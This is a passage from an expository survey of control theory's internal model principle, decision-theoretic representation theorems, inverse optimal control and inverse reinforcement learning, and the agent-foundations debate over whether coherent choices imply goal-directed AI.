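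The agent need not use the recovered model. A lookup table with an entry for every goal and history could meet the conditions, and the experimenter would then have to turn its outputs into a prediction.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* includes an odd case that clearly shows the gap between knowing and planning. Cifuentes's extension of the theorem covers even an environment that looks the same in every state, so the agent can never see whether a transition, such as a door opening, has occurred. The agent's first action commits it to one of two bets about how often a transition will occur. It can then move at random, because it will eventually take the right action in the right place often enough, and there is no penalty for taking a long time. It has to know the transition probability to choose the better bet, but it makes no other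 informed decision and may win without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes adds that the result might fail if speed counted as well as success, or if the goals concerned what the agent observes instead of the hidden states.

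## The internal model principle

A cruise control that sets the throttle only by the present error can keep a car close to 65 miles per hour on a hill, but not at exactly 65. At 65 the error is zero, just as it was on the level road, so the throttle would open no further than it did there and the car would slow down. To hold exactly 65, the device needs some way to keep the throttle further open while the error is zero. Francis and Wonham (1976), in *The internal model principle of control theory*, proved a general result of this kind for linear systems. If a controller removes error completely, and still does so when the controlled system changes slightly, it must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. This result concerns what the controller contains, whereas the good regulator theorem concerns only how a regulator's responses depend on the system's state.

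Engineers used such controllers long before anyone proved the theorem. Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, traces the background to research at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which had given linear feedback a sound mathematical basis by the 1930s. Feedback alone had to respond very strongly to errors to make the final error small, but adding an internal model allowed a moderate response to bring it to zero.

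### The terms

The "plant" is whatever the controller acts on, such as the car. The "exosystem" is the process outside the plant and the controller that generates disturbances, such as changes in the slope of the road, and any reference signal the plant has to follow, such as the path of an aircraft that an antenna is tracking. The exosystem runs by itself, unaffected by the controller. The "regulated variable" is the quantity the controller has to bring to zero, usually the gap between an actual value and a desired one. Regulation is "structurally stable", or robust, if it still succeeds after small changes in the plant's parameters, such as the car's weight or engine power.

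An exosystem describes a family of signals, not just one. For constant disturbances, its equation is

w(t+1) = w(t),

and the starting value determines which constant it produces. The controller has to cope with every member of the family.

### Removing a constant disturbance

Suppose the regulated variable y changes according to

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t) + u(t) + d,

where u is the controller's output and d is a constant disturbance of 1. If the controller does nothing, y settles at 2. Under proportional control, the output is a fixed multiple of the present error. With u = −0.5y, the two terms in y cancel and y settles at 1. A stronger response helps only a little. With u = −ky, the error settles at d/(0.5 + k), but once k reaches 1.5 the loop no longer settles at all, so the error always stays above 0.5.

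Now give the controller a memory z that keeps a running total of the errors:

z(t+1) = z(t) + y(t), u(t) = −0.5y(t) − 0.25z(t).

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error y | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Memory z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2.75 | 3.25 | 3.56 | 4 |

The total stops changing only when y is 0, and y stays at 0 only if 0.25z equals d. The memory therefore settles at 4, and the controller's output at −1. If d were 3, the memory would settle at 12. The same controller works for any constant d without being given its value.

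Engineers call the memory an integrator and the method integral control. Here the variation in the outcome dies away, whereas Conant and Ashby thought that regulation by error must always leave some. The controller can still correct an error only after it occurs.

### Why the integrator is a model of a constant

While the error is 0, the integrator's equation becomes z(t+1) = z(t), which is also the exosystem's equation for a constant disturbance. In this sense, the controller contains a copy of the process.

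The copy is necessary because the controller must keep cancelling d after the error has reached 0. To keep y at 0, the controller's output must equal −d at every step, but its only input is the error, and an input of 0 carries no information about d. The controller must therefore be able to produce −d from its own memory for every d that the exosystem can generate. *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience* (Bin, Huang and colleagues, 2022) sets out the same argument for nonlinear systems.

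A different disturbance requires a different copy. Suppose d alternates between 1 and −1, so that its equation is w(t+1) = −w(t). A plain running total is then the wrong memory, but it can be corrected by reversing the sign of the stored total at each step before adding to it.

| Memory | Final size of error, constant d of 1 | Final size of error, alternating d |
|---|---|---|
| z(t+1) = z(t) + y(t) | 0 | 0.89 |
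| z(t+1) = −z(t) + y(t) | 0.89 | 0 |

With the alternating disturbance, the ordinary integrator leaves a larger error than the 0.67 that would remain with no controller. If d grows steadily, the integrator leaves a constant error (0.4 when d rises by 0.1 at each step), and removing it takes a second integrator that adds up the values of the first. To cancel a steady hum, a controller needs an oscillator with the same frequency. Each regulated variable generally needs its own copy of the model, which is why Francis and Wonham wrote of a "suitably reduplicated" model.

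### What robustness adds

Perfect regulation doesn't require a model if nothing changes. With d = 1, the fixed correction u = −1 brings the error to 0 without any memory, but if d rises to 1.2, the error settles at 0.4. Bin and colleagues give an even simpler example, a system that contains no model but whose output equals the target for every input.

Varying the disturbance does not exclude every such controller. A controller that can measure d directly can use u = −d, which works for any disturbance and also needs no memory. But if wear reduces the effect of the controller's output by 10 per cent, the plant receives only 0.9u, and this controller cancels only nine-tenths of the disturbance.

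| Controller | Error if d = 1 | Error if d = 1.2 | Error if d = 1 and output is 10 per cent weaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| u = −d | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| with integrator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right output is now −d/0.9, and measuring d cannot reveal this. Only the remaining error shows that the correction is too weak. The integrator keeps adding up errors until its total reaches about 4.44, when the error is gone. Francis and Wonham accordingly concluded that a robust controller must use feedback from the regulated variable and that the feedback path must contain the model. The robustness requirement excludes trivial controllers, much as a limit on length excludes lookup tables in Altair's sketch.

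The changes may affect the plant but not the model in the controller. If the integrator leaks 1 per cent of its total at each step, the error settles at about 0.04 instead of 0. The theorem does not apply to this slightly imperfect controller. Nobody can measure an error of exactly zero, so an engineer who sees excellent regulation can't conclude from the theorem that the controller contains an exact copy.

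### A model without a separate part

In a living cell, the plant and the controller are hard to separate, so Eduardo Sontag, who co-wrote the 2022 review, proved a version of the principle that doesn't separate them. He replaced robustness with the condition that the output must respond to sudden changes in the input before returning to its usual level. This excludes the system whose output never moves. His theorem also needs some technical conditions on the equations.

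Bin and colleagues illustrate it with a common type of biochemical circuit. Let x and y be the amounts of two substances and u the strength of a stimulus. With all constants set to 1,

rate of change of x = u − x, rate of change of y = u/x − y.

For a constant stimulus, x settles at u, so u/x and y both settle at 1. If the stimulus doubles, y rises for a while and then returns to 1. The quantity z = y − ln x changes at the rate 1 − y, so it is a running total of the error, the gap between y and its usual level, although neither substance is one by itself.

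The integrator is a combination of two substances that also do other things, so no single molecule integrates the error. The theorem therefore establishes a definite structure, but not the separate subsystem with a narrow interface that Wentworth asked for.

### The abstract version

Wonham (1976), in *Towards an Abstract Internal Model Principle*, dropped the linear equations and proved a result about abstract automata. His 2018 version uses only sets and functions. Let x be the joint state of the exosystem, controller and plant, α(x) the next joint state, and γ(x) the controller's part of x. Let K be the set of target states, in which the error is zero. The theorem has four assumptions.

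1. Internal stability: wherever the joint system starts, it ends up in a set of states where the exosystem's state determines the states of the controller and the plant.
2. Perfect regulation: all the states in that set are target states.
3. Error feedback: while the joint system is in K, the controller's next state depends only on its present state.
4. Detectability: in the long run, any two different exosystem states lead to different sequences of controller states.

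Wonham illustrates the idea with the advice Mark Twain received as an apprentice river pilot: learn the river so well that you can "always steer by the shape that's in your head".

By the third assumption, the controller follows a rule of its own, α_C, while the error is zero. This rule satisfies

α_C(γ(x)) = γ(α(x)).

In other words, advancing the whole system by one step and then looking at the controller gives the same result as looking at the controller first and advancing it by its own rule. If two exosystem states corresponded to the same controller state, the controller would pass through the same sequence of states in both cases, which contradicts detectability. Each exosystem state therefore has its own controller state, and each step of the exosystem matches a step of the controller. In the worked example, z = 4 corresponds to d = 1 and z = 8 to d = 2.

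Wonham also proved a version that derives error feedback from robustness instead of assuming it. In this version, regulation must keep working when parameters change. The changes are varied enough to take the exosystem and the plant through all their possible states, but they don't alter the state the controller must move to next. The controller's next state therefore can't depend on theirs, and the rest of the argument is unchanged.

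### How strong the assumptions are

Many useful controllers violate the error feedback assumption, including the thermostat that kept a room between 18 and 21 degrees. With the heater on, the thermostat's next state depended on whether the room was at 18 or 19 degrees, although both temperatures were good.

Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, make the related criticism that if there is noise and the target includes some margin for error, a controller has to keep reacting to the noise to stay within that margin. They find it even harder to justify the assumption that each state of the environment corresponds to exactly one state of the whole system. They prove, without this assumption, that the controller models the whole system, including the plant and itself.

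This result needs fewer assumptions, but it is also weaker than it seems. Baltieri and colleagues count one system as a model of another if it behaves like a simplified version of the other system, with several of that system's states merged into one. They don't assume detectability, so even a controller that never leaves a single state counts as a model. They add that the model is a mapping described by an outside theorist, not a mechanism inside the controller.

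### Beliefs that ignore observations

In the same paper, Baltieri and colleagues connect this kind of model to the models cognitive scientists mean when they describe the brain as a Bayesian reasoner. They attribute beliefs to the controller in much the same way as Virgo and colleagues do, and prove that these beliefs change as they would in a simple form of Bayesian filtering, which means updating a belief about a changing hidden state. The filtering is "possibilistic" because the beliefs list possibilities without giving them probabilities.

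For the controller that cancels an alternating disturbance, z = 4 is the belief that the disturbance is now 1. At the next step, the controller changes z to −4, the belief that the disturbance is now −1, without using any observation. Its beliefs never overlap, so it couldn't have one state that means "red or green" and another that means "green or blue". Baltieri and colleagues conclude that control theory's notion of a model is a special case of the Bayesian one.

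It is an odd special case, because people usually value beliefs for their response to evidence. The integrator responds to evidence only while its total is climbing from 0 to 4, and the theorem describes the controller once the total has reached 4.

The framework also requires the controller to observe the plant's complete state. Virgo and colleagues point out that this limits its use for embodied agents, which usually sense only part of what they act on. A later theorem about good regulators, by the same four researchers, drops the requirement.

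### A bicycle spring and a rock

Thobani (2024) objects in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that Wonham's criteria for a model are too easy to satisfy. One of his examples is a bicycle with a suspension spring, riding over uneven ground that gradually levels out. He treats the ground as the exosystem, the frame as the plant and the spring as the controller. All four assumptions hold, and each ground height corresponds to a different spring length. But the spring matches the ground only because the ground is pushing on it at that moment, so nobody could remove the spring and use it to simulate the road ahead.

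One could require that the exosystem stop affecting the controller once regulation is perfect. Thobani responds with the example of a rock on a beach where high and low waves alternate. If the first wave is high, it throws the rock up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock to the seabed. The rock stays where that wave leaves it, and radioactive emissions inside it serve as a clock. The rock's position and the clock together determine whether the present wave is high or low, so someone can group the rock's states to match the waves, even though the rock isn't modelling them in any ordinary sense.

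Thobani argues that nobody could use the rock to predict waves, because each group would contain infinitely many clock states with nothing else in common. This is too strong for alternating waves, since a person who could count the clock's ticks would only need to know whether the number was odd or even. His better argument is that the match between the rock and the waves does nothing for the rock, whereas a genuine model should make predictions that guide behaviour.

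By that standard, the integrator is closer to a model than the spring or the rock. It keeps its total after the errors have stopped, and the total produces the correction. If someone changed z from 4 to 8, the controller would act as though d were 2 until new errors brought the total down again. But the integrator has no separate process that reads a prediction from z and uses it to choose an action.

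### A candidate selection theorem

Researchers in agent foundations have studied the principle directly. Harwood wrote *The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* during a Dovetail research fellowship, partly to find out whether the principle could serve as a selection theorem, a result that any system passing some performance test must have a certain structure. *Distilling the Internal Model Principle Part II* also discusses the principle in connection with selection theorems and the agent structure problem.

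Harwood's follow-up, *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle*, identifies an advantage of the principle over the good regulator theorem. Conant and Ashby's regulator responds to a series of independent random states, so its "model" covers only what state the system is in. The internal model also covers how the environment changes from one state to the next. Even so, Harwood does not think the principle is a good selection theorem for agent-like behaviour yet.

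A reader of the first post complained that the theorem seemed to assume its conclusion. Harwood replied, "That sounds about right," and added that Wonham also claims the assumptions hold naturally when a real controller is working. The complaint is fair for the version that assumes error feedback, because that assumption gives the controller its own rule and detectability makes the match one-to-one, which leaves little to prove. It is less fair for the linear theorem, which requires that regulation survive small changes in the plant, a condition stated without reference to memory or copies. An experimenter could also check this robustness from outside, at least approximately, by altering the plant and watching the error.

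### A model of the disturbance only

The controller in the worked example must copy only the equation for the disturbance. No part of it has to match the plant. Its response of −0.5y happens to cancel the plant's 0.5y, but −0.3y would also bring the error to 0.

Bin and colleagues therefore treat internal models of the plant as a separate subject from the principle. A hunting dragonfly can catch its prey within 150 milliseconds, but it needs at least 20 milliseconds to process what it sees. With such delays, feedback alone would probably be too slow, so neuroscientists suppose that the nervous system also predicts the results of its own commands.

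A planner needs to predict what would happen after different actions so that it can compare them. A copy of the exosystem can't supply these predictions, because the exosystem by definition does the same thing whatever the controller does. The theorem also takes the goal as given. A controller with an integrator can follow a new constant target as easily as it cancels a new constant disturbance, but it doesn't choose between targets or search for ways to reach them.

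Wonham acknowledged that his version represents only a "primitive" intelligence and leaves learning and adaptation as open questions. If a constant disturbance began to alternate, the integrator would leave a permanent error of 0.89, and the controller has no mechanism for finding a better model. Ashby's homeostat would at least switch to another connection if the error passed its limit.

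## Beliefs and desires inferred from choices

The internal model principle takes a controller's goal as given. An observer of an unfamiliar person or animal has to work out both its goals and its beliefs, which are easy to confuse, as with the driver who always turns left. Between 1926 and 1954, decision theorists found ways to infer both from choices. In their main results, called representation theorems, they proved that if someone's choices obey certain axioms, an observer can describe that person as maximising expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

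### Ramsey's method

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, wrote "Truth and Probability" in 1926 to show how to measure how strongly a person believes something. The established method was to see what odds the person would accept in a bet. Ramsey objected that an extra pound matters less to the rich than to the poor, and that some people like or dislike betting for its own sake. He therefore measured desires first and used them to measure beliefs.

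Ramsey assumed that people do what they think is most likely to get them what they want. Taylor later defined purpose by belief and desire too, but Ramsey had shown how to put numbers on them. Suppose that Anna prefers a painting to a book.

1. Find a proposition whose truth makes no difference to Anna in itself. Ramsey called such a proposition "ethically neutral". An example is that a certain coin will land heads.
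2. Check that she believes it to degree one half. She does if she is indifferent between "the painting if heads, the book if tails" and "the book if heads, the painting if tails".
3. Give the book a value of 0 and the painting a value of 100. These two numbers are arbitrary.
4. Find something that Anna values exactly as much as a toss of the coin for the painting or the book. If it is a lamp, the lamp's value is 50. If she values a coat exactly as much as a toss for the painting or the lamp, the coat's value is 75.
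5. Offer her a choice between the coat for certain and "the painting if it rains tomorrow, the book if it doesn't". If she is indifferent, her degree of belief p in rain satisfies 100p = 75, so p is 0.75.

In his general version, Ramsey compares differences in value. If Anna is indifferent between "A if heads, D if tails" and "B if heads, C if tails", then A is better than B by as much as C is better than D.

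*Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, by Richard Bradley, calls the options in such choices "conditional prospects". One of Bradley's examples, which nobody could actually offer, is that it will rain tomorrow if today is hot and snow if it isn't. Ramsey remarked that to discover how someone ranks every possible course of the world, an experimenter would need the power of the Almighty and would have to convince the subject that he had it. Real choices therefore cover only a small part of what the method requires.

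The last step also assumes that rain doesn't change how much Anna values the prizes. If the prize were a bicycle instead of a painting, she might turn down the gamble because cycling in the rain is unpleasant, and the experimenter would underestimate her belief in rain. Ramsey addressed this in a footnote by making the weather part of the prize, so that the experimenter measures the value of a bicycle in the rain. He then had to assume that there are both rainy and dry outcomes of every value.

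Ramsey began by treating degrees of belief as psychological facts that cause actions. Three years later, in *Probability and Partial Belief*, he instead treated probability as a consistency condition on the theory that people maximise expected utility. On the second reading, 0.75 is the number an observer must use for rain if the rest of the description is to fit Anna's choices, and it need not measure anything in her mind.

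### The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage

In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern assumed that the probabilities were known, as in a lottery, and inferred only the values from choices. Textbooks now usually state their theorem with four axioms.

1. Completeness: given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
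2. Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
3. Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.
4. Independence: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a lottery between A and C to a lottery between B and C with the same probabilities.

If a person's preferences obey these axioms, one can give each outcome a utility so that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The person's choices determine these utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The lamp is midway between the book and the painting on every such scale, but it makes no sense to say that Anna wants the painting twice as much as the lamp.

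People do sometimes violate the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais described the best-known case in 1953. Many people would choose 1 million francs for certain over a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of 5 million, an 89 per cent chance of 1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Yet many of them would also choose a 10 per cent chance of 5 million over an 11 per cent chance of 1 million. If u is the utility of each amount in millions, the first choice requires that

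0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0),

and the second requires the opposite. No utilities for amounts of money fit both choices. But an observer can still make them fit by counting "nothing, after turning down a certain million" as a different and worse outcome than an ordinary nothing.

The statistician Leonard Savage recovered probabilities as well as utilities in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an option, or "act", assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world. Savage assumed that a person can rank all acts consistently. His "sure-thing principle" requires that a choice between two acts doesn't depend on the states in which they have the same outcome. He also required that the ranking of outcomes be the same in every state, and that someone who would rather bet on rain than on heads for a small prize would also do so for a large one. The remaining axioms are more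 technical. One requires that the person can divide the possible states as finely as needed.

Savage proved that if a person's choices satisfy his axioms, exactly one set of probabilities fits the choices, and the utilities are fixed except for their zero and unit. This is true only if each outcome has the same utility in every state.

### The same choices with different beliefs

Without that proviso, the probabilities are not unique. Suppose someone chooses what to sell at a market stall. Two descriptions fit the same choices. In the first, the person believes to degree 0.5 that it will rain and has the utilities in the second and third columns of the table. In the second, the person believes to degree 0.8 that it will rain, and the utilities in the table are multiplied by 0.625 for rain and by 2.5 for dry weather.

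| Goods | Utility if it rains | Utility if it's dry | Expected utility with belief 0.5 | Expected utility with belief 0.8 and rescaled utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Umbrellas | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0.8 × 6.25 + 0.2 × 0 = 5 |
| Ice cream | 2 | 9 | 5.5 | 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 22.5 = 5.5 |
| Newspapers | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0.8 × 3.75 + 0.2 × 15 = 6 |

The two descriptions imply the same choices among all possible acts, because choice depends only on the product of belief and scale. For rain this product is 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5, and for dry weather it is 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5. Any other belief strictly between 0 and 1 would fit the same choices, given suitable scales.

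Watching the person learn doesn't help either. Suppose a barometer reading is three times as likely before rain as before dry weather. Bayes' rule raises a belief in rain of 0.5 to 0.75 and one of 0.8 to about 0.92. Under both descriptions, outcomes in the rain now count three times as much as outcomes in dry weather, so the choices still match.

Savage's axioms do not exclude the second description. They require the person to rank outcomes in the same order in the rain and in dry weather, and multiplying all the utilities in one state by a positive number preserves that order. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the mathematician Robert Aumann gave the example of a man who loves his wife and learns that she needs a dangerous operation. The man might prefer to bet on her survival even if he thought her death equally likely, because he would have little use for the winnings without her. An observer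 who applied Savage's theorem would conclude that he thought her survival more likely than her death.

### Why the description is as-if

Even where the numbers are unique, they may not correspond to anything inside the person. The proofs start with preferences and construct probabilities and utilities to fit them, however those preferences arise. They therefore apply equally to someone who multiplies probabilities by utilities, someone who follows habits that happen to be consistent, and a lookup table that lists the preferred option in every pair. This is why Wentworth did not count such theorems as proofs of agent structure.

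Savage would probably not have objected. In 1948 he and Milton Friedman had compared expected utility theory to a theory that an expert billiards player makes each shot as if he knew the formulas for the paths of the balls. Such a theory may predict the shots very well even if the player has never seen the formulas.

Consistent choices could be better evidence of stored values if the device that makes them is small. With 100 prizes, there are 4,950 coin-toss gambles between two different prizes, and 12,248,775 pairs of such gambles. A table of choices needs an entry for each pair, but a device that stores a value for each prize needs only 100 numbers and a rule for adding and comparing them. If the device is too small to hold the table, stored values are the obvious alternative, but the representation theorems don't take size into account. Stored values also would not establish that the device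 has a world model, because the coin's probabilities are given as part of the offer.

### Kalman's inverse problem

Control theorists reached a similar problem from the opposite direction. By the early 1960s, an engineer could choose a cost function, such as a weighted sum of squared error and squared effort, and calculate the control law that minimised it. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, report that designers often tried one cost function after another until the resulting controller looked good. These designers were using their own judgement, rather than the cost function, to decide whether a controller was good.

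In *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?* (1964), Rudolf Kalman asked which cost functions, if any, make a given control law optimal. *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator* (Yokoyama, 1969) credits him with the first published study of this question. Kalman considered only quadratic costs and linear control laws for linear systems with a single control variable, and assumed that the controller could measure the system's complete state.

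A small example shows why the answer isn't always yes. Let x be the error and u the control, with

dx/dt = x + u, u = −kx.

Without control, the error grows. With control, dx/dt = (1 − k)x, so the error dies away if k is greater than 1. Let the cost be the total over time of qx² + u², where q is the weight on error relative to effort. If q = k(k − 2), a little algebra shows that any control that eventually brings the error to zero costs

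k x₀² + the total over time of (u + kx)²,

where x₀ is the initial error. The second term is never negative, and it is zero when u = −kx. That control law is therefore the best one for this value of q, and no other q makes it optimal. The table shows the results when the error starts at 1.

| k | Weight q that makes the law optimal | Total squared error | Total squared effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | −0.94 | 2 | 3.125 |
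| 1.5 | −0.75 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 8 | 0.17 | 2.67 |

If k is between 1 and 2, the law stabilises the system but is optimal only for a negative q, which would mean that error is desirable. The last two columns show that the law with k = 1.5 takes as much effort as the one with k = 3 and leaves four times as much squared error. The law with k = 2 takes less effort than the one with k = 1.5 and also leaves less squared error. If these are the right measures of effort and error, nobody who disliked both, in whatever proportion, would choose k = 1.5.

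Kalman proved a general test of this kind. A stable control law is optimal if and only if its return difference has an absolute value of at least 1 at every frequency. The return difference measures how much feedback reduces the effects of variations in the system's components. In the example, it is k − 1 for very slow variations. When k is 1.5, it is 0.5, so feedback doubles their effect.

With this test, observations can refute the claim that a controller is optimal, but passing the test shows only that the controller behaves as if it were optimising. A controller with k = 3 acts as though it minimised 3x² + u², but it may just be an amplifier that someone adjusted by hand.

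The result also depends on which costs are allowed. Changing only the penalty on error would not make k = 1.5 optimal. Yokoyama showed that, for a controllable linear system with a linear control law, if the penalty on effort is quadratic, any non-negative penalty on error must be quadratic too. But if the cost is 1.6875x⁴ + u⁴, the law with k = 1.5 is optimal. Fourth powers penalise large efforts much more heavily than small ones, which favours a gentle correction spread over a longer time.

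### Human pilots who looked suboptimal

Obermayer and Muckler applied Kalman's idea to people. They took published equations that described how operators moved a control to reduce a displayed error, left out the operators' reaction time, and calculated the cost weights for which each equation would be optimal. In the simplest tracking task, a constant weight on error implied roughly the relation between the strength and speed of responses that an earlier experiment had found. In the more complicated tasks, many of the weights were negative, which taken literally means that the operators wanted some kinds of error. In one set of data, all eight cases had at least one negative weight.

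Obermayer and Muckler suggested several other explanations. An operator who minimised the absolute size of the error instead of its square might look suboptimal. The operators might also have responded to higher-order rates of change that the published equations omitted. In one case, adding such a response to the equation made all the weights positive. There were too few subjects, usually one for each condition, to distinguish between these explanations.

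They also described a 1960 study by Leonard, who varied the numbers in equations for human operators to see whether other settings would have produced less squared error. Trained people were usually close to the best settings. An exception was aileron control in a simulated F-80 jet, which the pilot had deliberately kept loose to concentrate on pitch. Skilful behaviour can look like a mistake if an analyst assumes the wrong goal.

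Obermayer and Muckler also recognised the opposite danger, that an analyst free to choose any cost function can call any control system optimal, even an unstable one. They accepted Kalman's restrictions partly to prevent this.

### Rewards that fit every policy

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell brought the inverse problem to machine learning in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy that earns as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with a policy, or examples of its behaviour, and looks for a reward function that would make the policy optimal. Ng and Russell hoped to use it to teach machines skills from demonstrations and to find out what natural systems optimise.

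They called the main difficulty "degeneracy", meaning that a large set of reward functions fits the same policy. In the extreme case, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains, the reward is zero for everything, so all policies earn the same and every one is optimal. Kalman's example had excluded this solution by giving squared effort a fixed weight of 1.

Ng and Russell chose among the candidates by looking for a reward that separates the observed policy as much as possible from the alternatives. For instance, if an animal always takes the left of two paths, the rewards for left and right could be 0 and 0, 1 and 0, or 0.6 and 0.5. If rewards must be between 0 and 1, this method selects 1 and 0. The method is a reasonable way to train a machine to go left, but its result is poor evidence that the animal strongly prefers left, because the result would be the same for an animal with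 a slight preference.

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They treated a policy as the output of a planner, which turns a reward function into actions and may do so badly. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer both the planner and the reward function.

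The well-trained rat that kept pressing a lever after its food had become repellent may have wanted to avoid the food but pressed out of habit. It may instead have valued pressing for its own sake and planned perfectly. It may also have hated pressing and had a planner that always picked the worst option, or it may have wanted nothing and had a planner that produced lever presses whatever the rewards were.

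Armstrong and Mindermann proved that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't eliminate the silly ones. Suppose the shortest program that reproduces the rat's policy is 1,000 bits long. Any planner and reward that together produce the policy amount to a program for it, so they can't be much shorter than 1,000 bits in total. But a planner that contains the 1,000-bit program and ignores rewards, paired with a reward of zero, is only slightly longer than that. The sensible explanation therefore can't be much simpler than this one, and it may well be more complex.

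Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that an observer needs further assumptions about the planner. The usual reading of the lever experiment, for example, assumes that long practice is more likely to create a habit than a desire to press the lever for its own sake. This is plausible, but it comes from knowledge of how rats learn, not from the record of presses.

### The coherence dispute

In agent foundations, the representation theorems became part of an argument about advanced AI. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that systems able to improve themselves would try to make their choices fit a utility function, because inconsistent choices waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field, developed this argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

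The best-known form of the argument is the money pump. Suppose a machine prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a penny to exchange any item for one it prefers. It can start with A, pay for C, then B, then A again, and end up three pennies poorer with the item it started with. Ramsey had made a similar point about beliefs in 1926. Someone who believes to degree 0.6 that it will rain, and also to degree 0.6 that it won't, would pay 60 pence for each of two tickets, one worth £1 if it rains and the other worth £1 if it doesn't. They would pay £1.20 and get back £1 whatever the weather.

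Yudkowsky argued that a sufficiently capable agent would not make mistakes of this kind that humans could spot, so it would look to them as if it maximised expected utility. Many readers also concluded that advanced AI would be goal-directed. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes being goal-directed as consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

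Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, rejected this step in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018). Any behaviour maximises some utility function over complete histories of the world. For a robot that only twitches, the function can give 1 to the histories in which the robot twitches as it actually does and 0 to all others. The machine that keeps paying pennies also maximises a function of this kind, one that gives 1 to histories that contain those payments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* summarises the argument: coherence excludes no history of behaviour, so it can't exclude behaviour that isn't goal-directed.

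Shah's construction, like the separate category of "nothing" that makes Allais's choices consistent with expected utility, has the observer describe the outcomes in more detail until the behaviour fits. A money pump gives a machine a reason to change only if its preferences depend on its pennies and its final item, and not on how it got them.

In discussion, Shah accepted that the claim "this system maximises expected utility" is not empty if an observer knows everything the system would do in other circumstances. For example, a system that could choose between gambles on whole histories might still violate the independence axiom. Shah did not think this rescued the original argument, since coherence would still not imply that AI is dangerous without assumptions about the world or the utility function.

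One response is to restrict utility functions to states of the world instead of histories. This rules out Shah's construction, much as Kalman's quadratic costs ruled out k = 1.5. But the restriction is an additional assumption about what the system cares about, and it doesn't follow from any coherence theorem. The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo argued in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* that such theorems have consequences for real behaviour only after people limit preferences to features they consider relevant. He thought it would be better to discuss goal-directedness directly and admit that human judgement is involved.

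Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed a connection. In his view, it matters whether maximising a utility function is the best explanation of the behaviour. "It is trying to win" is a short description of a chess program and predicts the results of future games. Shah's utility function for the same program would need to list the program's moves, so it explains no more than a record of those moves. "It values twitching" is a short description of the twitching robot, but "it twitches" is just as short and predicts as much.

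Fernandez's use of simplicity is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Fernandez used it to decide whether it is worth talking about goals at all, while they showed that it can't correctly divide a policy into goals and planning errors. Still, their result limits what an explanation in terms of goals can establish. The best short description of a weak chess program may be that it wants to win and plans badly, but simplicity alone doesn't justify preferring this to the claim that it wants to play exactly the games it plays.

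Grace agreed that coherence does not logically require goal-directed behaviour, but argued that pressure towards coherence would tend to produce it. For example, a creature that buys a red ball for fifteen blue ones and sells it again for ten loses five blue balls each round. If it becomes more coherent, it is more likely to settle on a fixed price of about twelve than to acquire a desire for the exact sequence of trades it used to make. It then wastes less, and so gets more of whatever it was trading for.

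This prediction is reasonable only for creatures that already want something like balls and can notice and correct their losses. A twitching robot loses nothing it cares about, so it has no pressure to change. Even the trader that has learned to avoid losses might contain only a rule that accepts any price better than twelve, with no model of the market and no plan.

Shah expected the inference from structure to behaviour to be more reliable. He wrote that he would expect goal-directed behaviour most of the time from a system known to explicitly represent a utility function and maximise its expected value. A stored function has to be fairly simple, unlike one that lists the right action for every history. However, an observer must find the stored function before using this argument, and the system's choices alone can't show that there is one.

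## The intentional stance and early agent-foundations work

A system's choices can't show whether it stores a utility function, but people routinely predict one another without finding one. Dennett (1971) based a definition on this practice in *Intentional Systems*, calling a system intentional if someone can explain and predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it and expecting it to act rationally on them. From 2008 on, writers in agent foundations developed new versions of this position and several older ones, often as formulas or algorithms, and faced many of the same counterexamples.

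### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett imagined a person playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its moves. From what he called the physical stance, the player would trace the energy of each input through the circuits. This would work in principle but take far too long. From the design stance, the player would follow the program's instructions and assume the machine carries them out. By 1971, according to Dennett, the best chess programs were too complex for even their designers to predict this way. The player's best hope was to take the intentional stance and work out the most rational move given the rules, the goal of checkmate and the information the computer has.

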